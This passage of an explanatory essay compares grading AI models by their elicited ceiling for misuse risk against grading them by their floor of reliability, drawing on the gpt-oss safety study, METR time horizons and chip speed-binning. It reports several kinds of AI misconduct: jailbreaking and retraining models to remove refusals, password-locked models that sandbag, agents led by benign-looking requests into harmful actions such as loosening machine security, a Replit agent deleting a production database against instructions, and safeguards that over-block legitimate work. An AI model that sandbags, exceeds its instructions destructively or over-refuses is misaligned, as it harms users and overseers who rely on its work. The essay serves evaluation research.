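$$\text{percentage solved} = 100 \times \left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is included because repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. If attempts are independent, $\alpha$ is 1, and a model with a 10% chance per attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, that falls to 28%. The team estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

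Whether a ceiling should allow for 367 attempts depends on the attacker. A well-funded group searching public source code for flaws can make hundreds of attempts on its own computers without anyone noticing, but a group trying to stay hidden inside a company's live network would probably be put off by needing that many.

### Marginal risk and the decision to release

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. This added danger is the model's marginal risk. In terms of test scores, it is roughly:

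$$\text{marginal capability} = \text{ceiling(new model)} - \text{highest ceiling among existing models}$$

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but according to OpenAI, at least one of the others came close on most of the tests. The company concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to attackers but would not significantly advance them.

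The researchers tested the rival models less thoroughly than the new one. They used jailbreaks to get past the rivals' refusals, but they didn't retrain those models or give them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what the rivals could do at worst. For OpenAI's decision, the error is on the side of caution, because it makes the new model's contribution look too large. But anyone who used the same scores to grade the rivals would rate them as safer than they are.

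Wallace and colleagues also raise a more basic weakness of marginal risk. A series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if no single one adds much. Suppose the best open model scores 48% on some test, the danger level is 60%, and developers accept any increase below 5 points. Three successive releases that add 4 points each will all pass, and the third will reach 60%. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

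OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that even the retrained gpt-oss was below High in both domains, which contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI had shown an early draft of the study to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, it added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and a new test of that skill using procedures that weren't available online.

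The study's method is still useful, but its model comparisons are out of date. In 2025, all the models in the study were well below High in cybersecurity. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, o3 was a useful comparison because it was one of the company's strongest models and still below High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) places GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the level above High. The rival open models are also out of date as a baseline, since an attacker can now download newer ones.

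### How hard the testers should try

People who want to grade models by the most they can be made to do disagree about how strong the testers need to be. Some think testers should use the strongest elicitation available. The AI Security Institute leans this way when it calls for testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". OpenAI followed the same principle when it tested gpt-oss using its best internal training methods.

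Grading a model by the most it can be made to do removes the need to guess who the attackers will be. If the best team in the world can't get a model to do something dangerous, an amateur probably can't either. This method also accounts for attackers getting better, because a technique that only one laboratory knows today may be public next year.

But "the strongest available" has no obvious stopping point, because a critic could always name another method that might have raised the score. One of the reviewers' urgent recommendations was that OpenAI apply best-of-N, which generates several attempts and picks the best, to all its evaluations. OpenAI declined because it had already tried something similar on some tests and expected little from repeating it on the rest. Wallace and colleagues list other methods they could have tried, such as scaffolds that delegate parts of a task to other agents,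 specialist hacking software, and combinations of several models. Their training data also contained no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, offers a way to decide when testers have done enough. Developers should test the model with a "bounding adversary", a team at least as dangerous as the attackers it stands in for. If this team can't get a harmful result, the attackers shouldn't be able to either.

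The test has four steps. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of secret weaknesses a model plants in a company's code each month. It designs a test task that resembles the harmful one, because it can't let the harm happen. It tries to get the model to score as high as possible on that task. It then uses the result to estimate an upper limit on the harm in real use.

The argument that the testing team is strong enough depends mostly on its size and skill relative to real attackers. In Redwood Research's example, the developer employs 100 full-time contractors to attack the model. They probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse it, and each is probably more skilled. The contractors may be weaker than the worldwide community of people who improve open-source AI tools, but they can read about the better methods that community publishes as easily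 as a terrorist can, so they keep their advantage.

This helps with the problem that an incomplete test can understate the ceiling. A strong test team can use conditions that the attackers can't, so its result may exceed anything they could reach even if the team leaves some conditions out. If $T$ is the set of conditions the team tries and $S_a$ is the set open to attacker $a$, the developer needs:

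$$\text{ceiling}(T) \geq \text{ceiling}(S_a) \quad \text{for every attacker } a \text{ that the grade covers}$$

The invented programming model from earlier completed 71% of its tasks with the best scaffold the testers tried and would have completed 78% with a better one. If amateurs could reach 62% and a criminal gang 68%, the testers' 71% is high enough for a grade that covers those two groups. Neither group could build the better scaffold, so its existence doesn't affect that grade. If a government's hacking unit could build it, 71% would be too low for a grade that also covers that unit.

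The inequality is hard to verify because developers don't know exactly who will attack or what they can do, and they can't observe $\text{ceiling}(S_a)$ directly. A skilled team can also miss a trick that a less skilled person happens to find. Comparing the testers' labor and skill with the attackers' makes the grade plausible, but a safety margin has to cover the remaining doubt. The comparison also covers only human attackers. A model that is sandbagging may hide an ability from both testers and attackers until some situation brings it out, and Redwood Research treats that as a separate problem.

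### Why open weights are harder

A bounding adversary represents attackers at a particular time. Prompting, scaffolds and training methods keep improving, so a team that is stronger than the attackers this year may be weaker than those two years from now. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community".

It suggests two remedies. Developers can forecast how much better attackers will get, or they can repeat the tests regularly and respond if the results become dangerous. Repeating the tests works as long as the weights stay secure on the developer's servers. If a new scaffold makes a model much better at hacking, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model.

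With open weights, the developer can run the new test but can't do much about the result. People who already have the model can keep using it, and OpenAI acknowledges in its card that it can't revoke their access or add protections to their copies. The grade at release therefore has to cover later attackers too, which requires a forecast or a wide margin. Neither gives the assurance of a test against current attackers.

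Open weights also strengthen the case for a very capable test team, even if the developer is mainly worried about novices. A novice couldn't carry out the training that OpenAI did, but one skilled person could, and could then post the result online for any novice to download. Wallace and colleagues point out that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. The test may therefore need an expert with a large budget to retrain the model and a beginner to use the result.

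Before releasing a model, developers can try to lower the ceiling on what it can be made to do by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, which was trained on about half as much biology-related material as o4-mini, another OpenAI model with similar general ability. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, they scored about the same on the biology tests, so the filtering hadn't noticeably lowered the ceiling. Wallace and colleagues suggest this also means attackers might not quickly gain much by training the model on the missing material.

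### The cost of planning for unlikely attackers

A test team can also be too strong. If it reaches a score that no real attacker would, the model goes into a more restricted tier than it needs to, and the extra restrictions burden legitimate users without guarding against a real threat. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match their effort to what relevant attackers would realistically achieve, given the attackers' resources and alternatives.

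An attacker's alternatives to the model matter because the attacker who can reach the highest score with it may benefit least from it. A national weapons laboratory might reach a very high score, but it already employs experts who can do the work, so restricting the model wouldn't make the laboratory less dangerous. A small group with some scientific training might reach a lower score and still be able to do something it couldn't do before.

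Restrictions can measurably reduce a model's usefulness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Claude Mythos is for organizations that have applied for access for beneficial work in those fields. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) reports that when Anthropic compared version 5.1 of each, Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap by interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

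The biology safeguards also blocked too much. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on an earlier version of Fable by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company continued to block work with both good and bad uses, such as virology and toxicology.

These figures measure how much safeguards can burden honest users. The burden would be the same whether or not the grade was right, so the figures aren't evidence that Anthropic graded the model too high. Better safeguards can reduce the burden without changing the grade, as with the 85% cut, and so can an access program like the one for Mythos. Neither remedy is available for open weights, where the main way to restrict a dangerous model is not to release it. If developers overestimate the ceiling, nobody gets the open model, and they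 can't correct an underestimate after release. Developers of open models therefore have the most to gain from choosing the attacker accurately.

### What institutions advise and developers do

Official and industry guidance mostly combines the two views. The AI Security Institute asks its researchers to try every prompting technique that could improve a model's performance and to fix obvious failures before they accept a low score. Its checklist also requires a baseline, a pilot study, and precautions against leaking test answers into the material used for elicitation. Researchers record negative results so that others don't repeat work that didn't help. The institute also uses elicitation to work out what different kinds of attackers could do.

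The Frontier Model Forum recommends simulating several kinds of attacker, from people who rely on common jailbreaks to sophisticated groups that can remove a model's safety training. It says developers should keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for testing, and may train them further in the dangerous skill being tested. Its reason is that even attackers with few resources can currently get past standard safety training.

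The forum also tells testers to ask why a model failed. Failures caused by a bad prompt or a broken tool are easy to fix, so they shouldn't count as evidence that the model is safe. Some attackers might overcome other obstacles, but only in certain situations. The remaining failures, which come from limits on what the model can do, are the best evidence that it is safe. Because methods often improve quickly after a model comes out, the forum also recommends leaving a buffer for techniques that don't exist yet. It warns that attackers might combine models, using one for ideas and another for practical details, which a test of either model alone would miss.

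More than a hundred researchers and officials from companies, governments, universities and civil society contributed to a set of research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They want developers of open-weight models to test for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. They say such tests are uncommon and that it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behavior when attackers can modify it. They also want evaluation reports to state how testers elicited the model's performance, the system version, the test environment and the assumptions connecting the results to real risks.

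Some developers now include tests of models without refusals in their published safety assessments. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, using a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. This version fell well short of the skill needed, and the ordinary version refused to take part. In September 2026, Anthropic included a helpful-only version in the same kind of test for Mythos 5.1.

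The June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 shows how the choice of attacker affects a grade. Anthropic placed the model at a level that concerns making known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it fell short of the next, which concerns making new ones. Anthropic called the second judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

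OpenAI's Critical grade for GPT-6 Astra is also based on the most the model can do. OpenAI says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", without a person guiding each step. A model reaches the Critical level if it can develop working attacks of all severity levels on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI set these conditions before the release and assessed Astra with automated benchmarks and expert judgment.

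## The case for grading by the least a model delivers

A company choosing a model to handle refunds has little use for a grade based on the most that experts can get out of it. The company will run the model with one set of tools and instructions, and its customers will write whatever they like. It wants a level of performance it can plan around even in poor conditions, like the one a speed rating gives the buyer of a processor. The grade should therefore be the floor, which is the model's lowest score under any of the stated conditions.

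A model's worst performance matters more when no one checks its work before it takes effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a programmer reviews a coding assistant's work first, whereas the output of an agent working alone is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. The paper mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. In an average score, that deletion counts as one failed task, the same as a formatting error.

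Buyers can check every output themselves, but they pay for that checking, so a model that is right 95% of the time may save them little. The research priorities from the Singapore meeting (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) call reliability and security concerns leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents. Models with high general ability can still fall short at real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of capabilities.

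### Succeeding every time

One way to measure reliability is to give a model the same task several times and count it as solved only if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that all $k$ succeed is:

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ succeed}) = p^k$$

A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to succeed on 99.4% of attempts.

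Real failures tend to cluster on particular tasks, which raises a model's score on the eight-attempt test for a given average. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of solving every task, while another always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Both average 90%, but the first passes the eight-attempt test on 43% of tasks and the second on 90%. The second is also easier to use, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else.

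Actual models fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the model had had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

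### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested the reliability of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on jobs such as web research, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They ran every task five times under the same conditions, and also in five different wordings. They also made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data that tools returned, and asked each agent to state its confidence in its work.

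From these runs they calculated 12 metrics. The one for consistent outcomes gives each task a score based on $q$, the share of attempts that succeed, and averages these scores over all tasks. The score for one task works out as:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - 4q(1-q)$$

A task contributes 1 to the consistency score if the agent solves it in all five attempts or fails it in all five. It contributes 0.36 if the agent solves it four times and only 0.04 if the agent solves it three times. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so a buyer has to read the score alongside accuracy.

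Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, Rabanser and colleagues found only small overall improvements in reliability, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on repeat attempts. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem and doesn't always pick the same one.

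Most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. This is a problem for sellers, who can maintain the tools but can't control how customers phrase things. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, and they broke the rules of the customer service tasks much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation.

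The study covers two benchmarks, one of them very small, with one scaffold for each. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest available. The study is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but weaker evidence about how reliable the best agents are now.

Its robustness metrics are also averages, which can hide a low minimum score. Suppose a model scores 80% with the original instructions and 80%, 78%, 76%, 74% and 52% with five rewordings. The rewordings average 72%, so the model keeps 90% of its original performance, but a customer who uses the last wording gets 52%.

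### How long a task a model can be trusted with

Another approach is to fix the success rate and find the hardest tasks the model can do at that rate. METR, an evaluation group, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, called the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. This is closer to speed binning than an ordinary benchmark score is, because a chip maker also fixes the standard of correctness and looks for the highest speed at which the chip meets it.

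Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the 50% horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. But few buyers would consider the 50% horizon a guarantee, because a model fails about half its attempts at tasks of that length.

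Requiring 80% success instead of 50% greatly shortens a model's time horizon. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, about a fourteenth as long. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its 50% horizon would be only about three times its 80% horizon. The larger gap fits the GPT-5 results, in which tasks of similar length ranged from always solved to never solved.

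METR's curve has roughly this form, where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The two February figures fix $h$ and $\beta$, so it's possible to extend the curve to stricter requirements:

| Required success rate | Longest task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours | METR's estimate |
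| 80% | 63 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 14 minutes | Extended curve |
| 95% | 3 minutes | Extended curve |
| 99% | 9 seconds | Extended curve |

The last three rows show how sensitive the answer is to the success rate a buyer asks for, but they are unsuitable as ratings. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems barely changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. The 90% and 95% rows fall in that range, where length poorly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate, since even a perfect model can't score above 99% if one task in a hundred is broken.

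Even the 50% figures are uncertain. After METR corrected an error in its method in March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but hardly changed the doubling time.

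A critic could reply that reliability arrives only a little later than capability. METR finds very similar trends in time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates. If both horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months and stayed fourteen-fold apart, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about 14 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, credits most of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes.

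That doesn't contradict what Rabanser and colleagues found, because the two groups mean different things by reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing 138. Fewer errors per step let the agent finish longer tasks, which raises its measured accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues asked whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. An agent working at the limit of its ability often won't, however much that limit has improved.

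METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on agents in the company's own laboratory. The agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models.

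Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with horizons projected from benchmarks. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam had to convert scores on one index into METR's units to get these ratios, and critics have objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. The gap is still large enough that a company shouldn't assume a benchmark horizon will hold for its own work.

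### Wrong guesses

When a model can't answer a question, it can admit that or guess. Users can work around a missing answer, but they may not notice a wrong guess until they have acted on it.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A model can only decline at the right moment if it can tell when it's likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence had become better at separating their successes from their failures in the customer service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse at this than older ones.

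Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first has a hallucination rate of 60%, so it gives 240 wrong answers and declines 160 questions. The second has a rate of 10%, so it gives 40 wrong answers and declines 360. Their accuracy is the same, but about 29% of the first model's answers are false, compared with 6% of the second's. A model could reduce its hallucination rate to zero by declining every question it was unsure of, so a floor grade would need a minimum accuracy as well as a limit on wrong guesses.

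### Ordinary requests that lead to harm

Some failures do more damage than a wrong answer, and they don't require a hostile user. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer. In one of its examples, a user asks for a new account with limited access to a machine. The agent creates the account but also turns on password logins for the whole machine, which makes every account easier to attack.

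To find such cases, the researchers had a language model read a harmless task, identify damage an agent might plausibly do along the way, and reword the request slightly to make that damage more likely. They then ran the agent and revised the wording based on what it did, while requiring the request to stay realistic and innocent. They counted only cases where the agent deliberately took the harmful step, not slips such as clicking Delete instead of Save.

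The search led Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to cause harm for up to 72.5% of the starting requests in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks involving several applications. A normal user wouldn't see these rates, because the researchers chose requests that looked risky and kept refining them. But harmless wordings with very bad results do exist, and a determined search can find many of them. Wordings that worked on one agent often worked on others too, so a buyer can't count on avoiding the problem by switching models.

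### Why a strict minimum doesn't work

A chip has to be right on essentially every operation. At 3 GHz, one error in a billion cycles would mean three errors a second, and no maker would sell such a chip at any speed. Makers can therefore treat correctness as pass or fail and grade only speed. An AI model that does 90% of its work correctly may be worth buying, so its grade has to include a success rate, and different buyers will want different rates.

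AI developers and buyers have no agreed list of operating conditions like the one on a processor's data sheet. They would have to decide which languages, document formats, tool failures and ways of phrasing a request to include.

Hostile inputs are the hardest to include in a worst-case grade. A customer may type instructions meant to make a refund agent pay out too much, or hide them in a document that the agent will read. The 2025 jailbreaking competition suggests that a minimum over everything an attacker might type could be close to zero for every model. Such a grade would be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between products. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their metrics.

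Supporters of floor grades can answer most of this by promising less. The seller states the conditions, and the tester certifies a low quantile of the scores in place of the minimum. If $D$ is a stated distribution of conditions, such as a year of a company's real requests with their usual tool failures, the 5% quantile is:

$$Q_{0.05} = \max\{\,v : P_{c \sim D}(s(c) \geq v) \geq 0.95\,\}$$

The 5% quantile is the score that the model matches or beats in at least 95% of conditions. Its advantage over the minimum is that testers can use a random sample to put a lower bound on it. Suppose they draw 59 conditions at random, measure the model accurately in each, and find that its lowest score is 64%. If the 5% quantile were below 64%, all 59 draws would have had to miss the lowest-scoring 5% of conditions, and the chance of that is at most $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The testers can therefore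 certify with 95% confidence that the 5% quantile is at least 64%. To certify the 1% quantile with the same confidence, they would need 299 conditions.

The certificate is useful only to the extent that $D$ matches the buyer's work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the software that runs the agents and the judge that marks their work. A tester would have to publish these details with the grade.

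A quantile also gives no protection against someone who deliberately looks for the bad 5%. Resistance to attack needs its own figure, reported with the attacker's skill and number of attempts. Serious accidents need one as well, because most of an agent's failures are harmless and a few are disastrous. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for this reason and treat it as a separate requirement. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent does serious damage in fewer than one run in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a single case.

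### A low floor doesn't make a model safe

A high floor proves that a model is useful for the work and conditions the test covered, but not that it is safe. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

A low floor doesn't prove that a model is safe either. Its low scores may come from refusals that an attacker can remove, as with gpt-oss in biology. An attacker who can keep trying can also misuse an unreliable model. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is about one in a hundred million, so no business would depend on it for that task. But an attacker who needs only one success in eight attempts would get it 57% of the time.

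## Whether testers can find the worst conditions

Testers set a floor or ceiling by searching for the conditions in which a system does worst or best. Chip makers have a big advantage in this search because they usually know beforehand whether changing a condition will improve or worsen the result.

### Why a few extreme settings can be enough for a chip

In Microchip's table of delay factors, every step toward lower voltage or higher temperature makes the chip slower. If that holds over the whole range a rating covers, engineers don't need to test the middle. Let $f(V,T)$ be the chip's top frequency at supply voltage $V$ and temperature $T$. Then:

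$$\min_{V,\,T} f(V,T) = f(V_{\text{lowest}},\, T_{\text{highest}})$$

Engineers call a combination of extreme settings a corner. For a given chip running given data, one test at the hot, low-voltage corner covers every other combination of temperature and voltage.

The saving depends on knowing the direction of each effect. Suppose a system's performance depends on ten conditions, each with a low end and a high end. If testers know which end of each is worse, they need one test. If they don't know, but the direction never changes, they can find out in 11 tests by varying one condition at a time. If the worse end of each condition depends on how the others are set, the worst case could be at any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ corners. And if performance can be worst in the middle of a range, testing every corner may still miss the worst case.

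### When heat makes a chip faster

*Ti-states* (Zu, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured how fast the circuits of a 28-nanometer AMD processor ran between 0 °C and 80 °C. At 1.1 volts, the circuits slowed slightly as they warmed. At 0.9 volts, their speed hardly changed. At 0.7 volts, they ran more than 15% faster at 80 °C than at 0 °C. A maker that tested this chip only when hot would measure its slowest speed at 1.1 volts but its fastest speed at 0.7 volts.

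Heat slows a transistor by making electric charge move less easily, but it also speeds the transistor up by lowering its threshold voltage. The lower threshold has more effect when the supply voltage is close to the threshold. Heat therefore makes a transistor slower overall when the supply is far above the threshold, and faster when it is only a little above.

Engineers call this reversal temperature inversion. They could once ignore it, because in 250-nanometer chips it began more than 1.5 volts below the normal supply voltage. On the AMD processor it began between 0.9 and 1 volt, and half of the graphics unit's standard operating settings were below that. Zu and colleagues say the voltage at which inversion begins may differ between chips of the same design, and that makers could measure it during binning.

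In their data, the programs that disturbed the supply voltage most at one temperature also did so at the others, so the effects of heat and of the program were independent. With 40 programs and five temperatures, a tester could therefore find the worst program at one temperature and then run only that program at the other four, which takes 44 runs instead of 200.

Temperature inversion means that makers have to test cold chips as well as hot ones. Sometimes even that isn't enough. Lasbouygues, Wilson and colleagues (2004), in *Temperature Dependence in Low Power CMOS UDSM Process*, simulated the same path of ten logic cells in two manufacturing processes that differed only in their threshold voltages:

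| Temperature | Delay in process A | Delay in process B |
|---|---|---|
| −40 °C | 2.178 ns | 3.197 ns |
| 25 °C | 2.263 ns | 3.032 ns |
| 125 °C | 2.178 ns | 2.868 ns |

In process B the path is slowest when cold, so a tester who checks both temperature extremes finds the worst case. In process A the delay is exactly the same at both extremes, so a tester might conclude that temperature doesn't matter. But at room temperature the path takes 4% longer than at either extreme, which is more than the 3% guardband in Zeng's illustration. This happens because the path contains both rising and falling signals, which respond to heat in opposite ways. These results come from simulations. The paper's simplified formula puts the slowest point for process A at −40 °C, so a tester who relied on it would have checked the wrong temperature.

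### Slow paths that nobody predicted

The data passing through a chip can take vastly more values than its temperature and voltage, so testers rely on software to predict which paths are slowest. Zeng checked such predictions on a Motorola processor. The software listed 2,490 paths as the slowest, and a test generator searched for inputs that would exercise the suitable ones. Zeng compared the top frequency in each kind of structural test with that in the functional tests.

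| Structural test | 14 packaged chips | Chips still on the wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted slow paths from register to register | 19.4% faster | 9.3% faster |
| Predicted slow paths through memories or across clock ticks | 3.4% faster | 7.9% slower |
| Switching tests that avoid the memories | 1.4% faster | 1.9% slower |
| Switching tests that include the memories | 0.1% slower | 1.0% slower |
| Memory self-test | 1.9% slower | 3.8% slower |

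A switching test checks whether a point in the circuit can change its value within one tick, whichever path the change takes. These tests covered 70% to 78% of possible faults, and the set that included the memories came closest to the functional result. The tests of simple register-to-register paths did worst because they left out the memories. Testers who searched broadly did better than those who concentrated on the predicted worst cases.

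The wafer results come from 411 chips, except those in the second row, which come from 207. Relative to the functional tests, every kind of test ran slower on the wafer than on the packaged chips. Zeng suggests that differences in production lot, electrical environment and cooling might explain this. A maker that had used the packaged chips to calculate a 19% correction for the simple path tests would have overcorrected on the wafer by about 10 percentage points.

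The functional tests weren't a perfect reference either. A few chips on the wafers did far worse in the switching tests than in the functional ones. Zeng attributes this to defects that delay signals, most by a large amount and a few by a small one. Zeng tested the 14 packaged chips at room temperature, so their results compare data patterns under one mild condition, and a different path might be the slowest in a hot chip.

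Zeng later ran the path tests one at a time on 254 chips and compared the measured order of the paths with the predicted order. A typical chip scored about 0.74 on a scale where identical orders score 1 and unrelated orders score about 0.5. Removing the 70 worst-predicted paths, about a tenth of the total, raised the typical score by about 0.1. In a later experiment on a quad-core AMD processor, described in *On Evaluating Speed Path Detection of Structural Tests*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues again found a significant number of speed-limiting paths that nobody had predicted to be critical.

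### Prompts have no known order

Testers of AI models have much less to guide them. They know that more attempts and more computing time usually help, but they can't order prompts on a scale and move toward the end where the model does best. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tried a range of prompts, including Bible verses, on several models. Unrelated text sometimes raised scores as much as prompts written to improve performance, and a prompt that worked well on one model was a poor guide to what would work on another.

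Scaffolds can have even larger effects. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of a set of software flaws of a common type. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. An ordinary safety margin would not have covered that increase.

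Testers can make up for some of this ignorance by automating the search, as Kim did for voltage drops in chips and Jones and colleagues did for requests that lead agents to cause harm. An automated search can prove that a bad condition exists, but when it stops finding worse ones, testers can't tell whether they have found the worst condition or only reached the limit of their search method.

### Experiments with a known answer

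One way to judge a search method is to try it where the researchers already know what it should find. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to do good work only when a prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password let the researchers measure a model's true score. They then tried to bring out the same performance without using it. The share of the hidden performance that a method recovers is:

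$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}} - s_{\text{locked}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{locked}}$ is the score without the password, $s_{\text{password}}$ is the score with it, and $s_{\text{after}}$ is the score after the attempt. If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after further training, the training recovered 80% of what was hidden.

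The researchers worked with models of about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. Training on good worked examples recovered nearly all of the performance on every task except explaining errors. When the answers were long, one example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from a single letter than from a full solution.

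Training a locked model on examples from one branch of mathematics also restored its performance in the others, often even when each branch had its own password. This suggests that testers don't need an example of every dangerous task. But examples from a subject in which the model had never been locked did little to unlock the rest.

The method did worse when the examples were poor because they came from a weaker model. The locked models then outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below their own true scores. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens tests such as the one in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude.

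Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognize good answers, not examples of them. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, where the locked model sometimes found a correct solution by itself. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model almost never solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to reward.

A password is also an artificially simple way to hide an ability, so the researchers built very small models that had been locked from the start of training instead of afterwards. Unlocking those took two to four times as many examples, which was still not many. *The Elicitation Game*, a later study that used a lock that was harder to remove, also found that further training worked best. Prompts with worked examples helped somewhat, but directly adjusting the model's internal activity didn't help.

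### Telling a sandbagger from a weak model

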